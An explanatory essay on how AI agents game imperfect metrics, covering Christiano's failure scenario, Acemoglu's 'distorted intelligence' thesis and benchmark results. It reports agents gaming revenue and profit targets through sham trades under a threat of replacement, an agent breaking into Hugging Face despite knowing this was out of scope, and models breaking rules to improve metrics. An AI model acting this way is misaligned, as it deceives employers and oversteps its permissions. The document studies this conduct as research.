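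Christiano expects people to notice and improve faulty proxies at first. As the systems become more complicated, people will need AI to make the repairs too, and that AI will also be pursuing something measurable. A police force might then keep improving its figures by suppressing complaints. He was describing how society could gradually lose control of its future, which is far more serious than a firm promoting the wrong people. In the comments, he said he thought people would more likely than not solve enough of the problem to avoid a catastrophe.

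The reply *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues that people usually find out where a new method fails and stop using it there. For example, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to solve problems with many constraints in the 1940s, and later used it to plan his own diet. The first diet it produced included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he ruled out vinegar, the next one included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he stopped using the method for his diet and went back to eating sensibly.

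This holds for mistakes that anyone can see. But a ranking of call-centre staff that is biased against an accent looks just like an accurate one, so managers would see nothing as obviously wrong as the vinegar. Dantzig could also ignore the computer's advice, but an AI agent with access to a company's accounts may have acted before anyone notices a mistake.

Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes a different objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought Christiano's story did not fit what economists know about agents who act on other people's behalf. A twelve-year-old king who needs someone to run his kingdom is not obviously worse off with a cleverer adviser. Similarly, a firm may do better with a very capable agent pursuing a slightly wrong target than with a poor one pursuing the right target. But this depends on how wrong the target is and what the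 agent is willing to do to reach it.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu traces that willingness to the way AI companies train their models. He argues that training rewards models for scoring well on imperfect measures, such as user approval and test scores, and so produces models that cheat, flatter and sound too sure of themselves. He calls this "distorted intelligence". His main example is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the agents' recorded reasoning, an acknowledgement that such an attack was out of scope is followed by "However task impossible, peers doing it."

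Acemoglu also suspects that training a model for one task after another distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can be sure. He recommends limiting models to clearly defined kinds of work and giving them simpler metrics that are harder to game. Simplicity alone isn't enough, though, because some agents readily game revenue targets, which are about as simple as business targets get.

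*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated coffee trade where AI agents ran six firms, including two competing roasters. When the agents were only trying to maximise profit, none of the models under test messaged its competitor. The researchers then told the agents running both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, and that nothing else would count. No model had reached that much revenue without a target.

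OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, was willing to trade coffee back and forth with its competitor at absurd prices, so that both could record large sales without gaining anything. This happened in all three runs when another copy of Astra ran the competitor, in all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, although it had the same target.

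A profit target did not solve the problem. Under loose accounting rules, two copies of Astra found a way to inflate profit as well, and in one run a roaster turned away real customers to protect the false gain. Stricter rules for valuing stock made trades at inflated prices rare. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped them. The agents then tried to reach the target honestly, but it still encouraged bad business decisions, such as selling coffee for less than it had cost them.

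Three runs per pair is very few, and most employers would not tell an agent that profit is irrelevant. But agents also break rules under milder pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated tasks in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would improve a performance figure. The models broke rules in 0 to 63 per cent of runs, and most did so in at least 25 per cent. The rate was often almost as high when the instructions only mentioned the desired figure as when they demanded it.

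An employer could not have told from their results which agent in the coffee trade was more honest. In the main test, which set no targets, Sonnet and Astra earned far more than any other model, and their profits were within about 10 per cent of each other.
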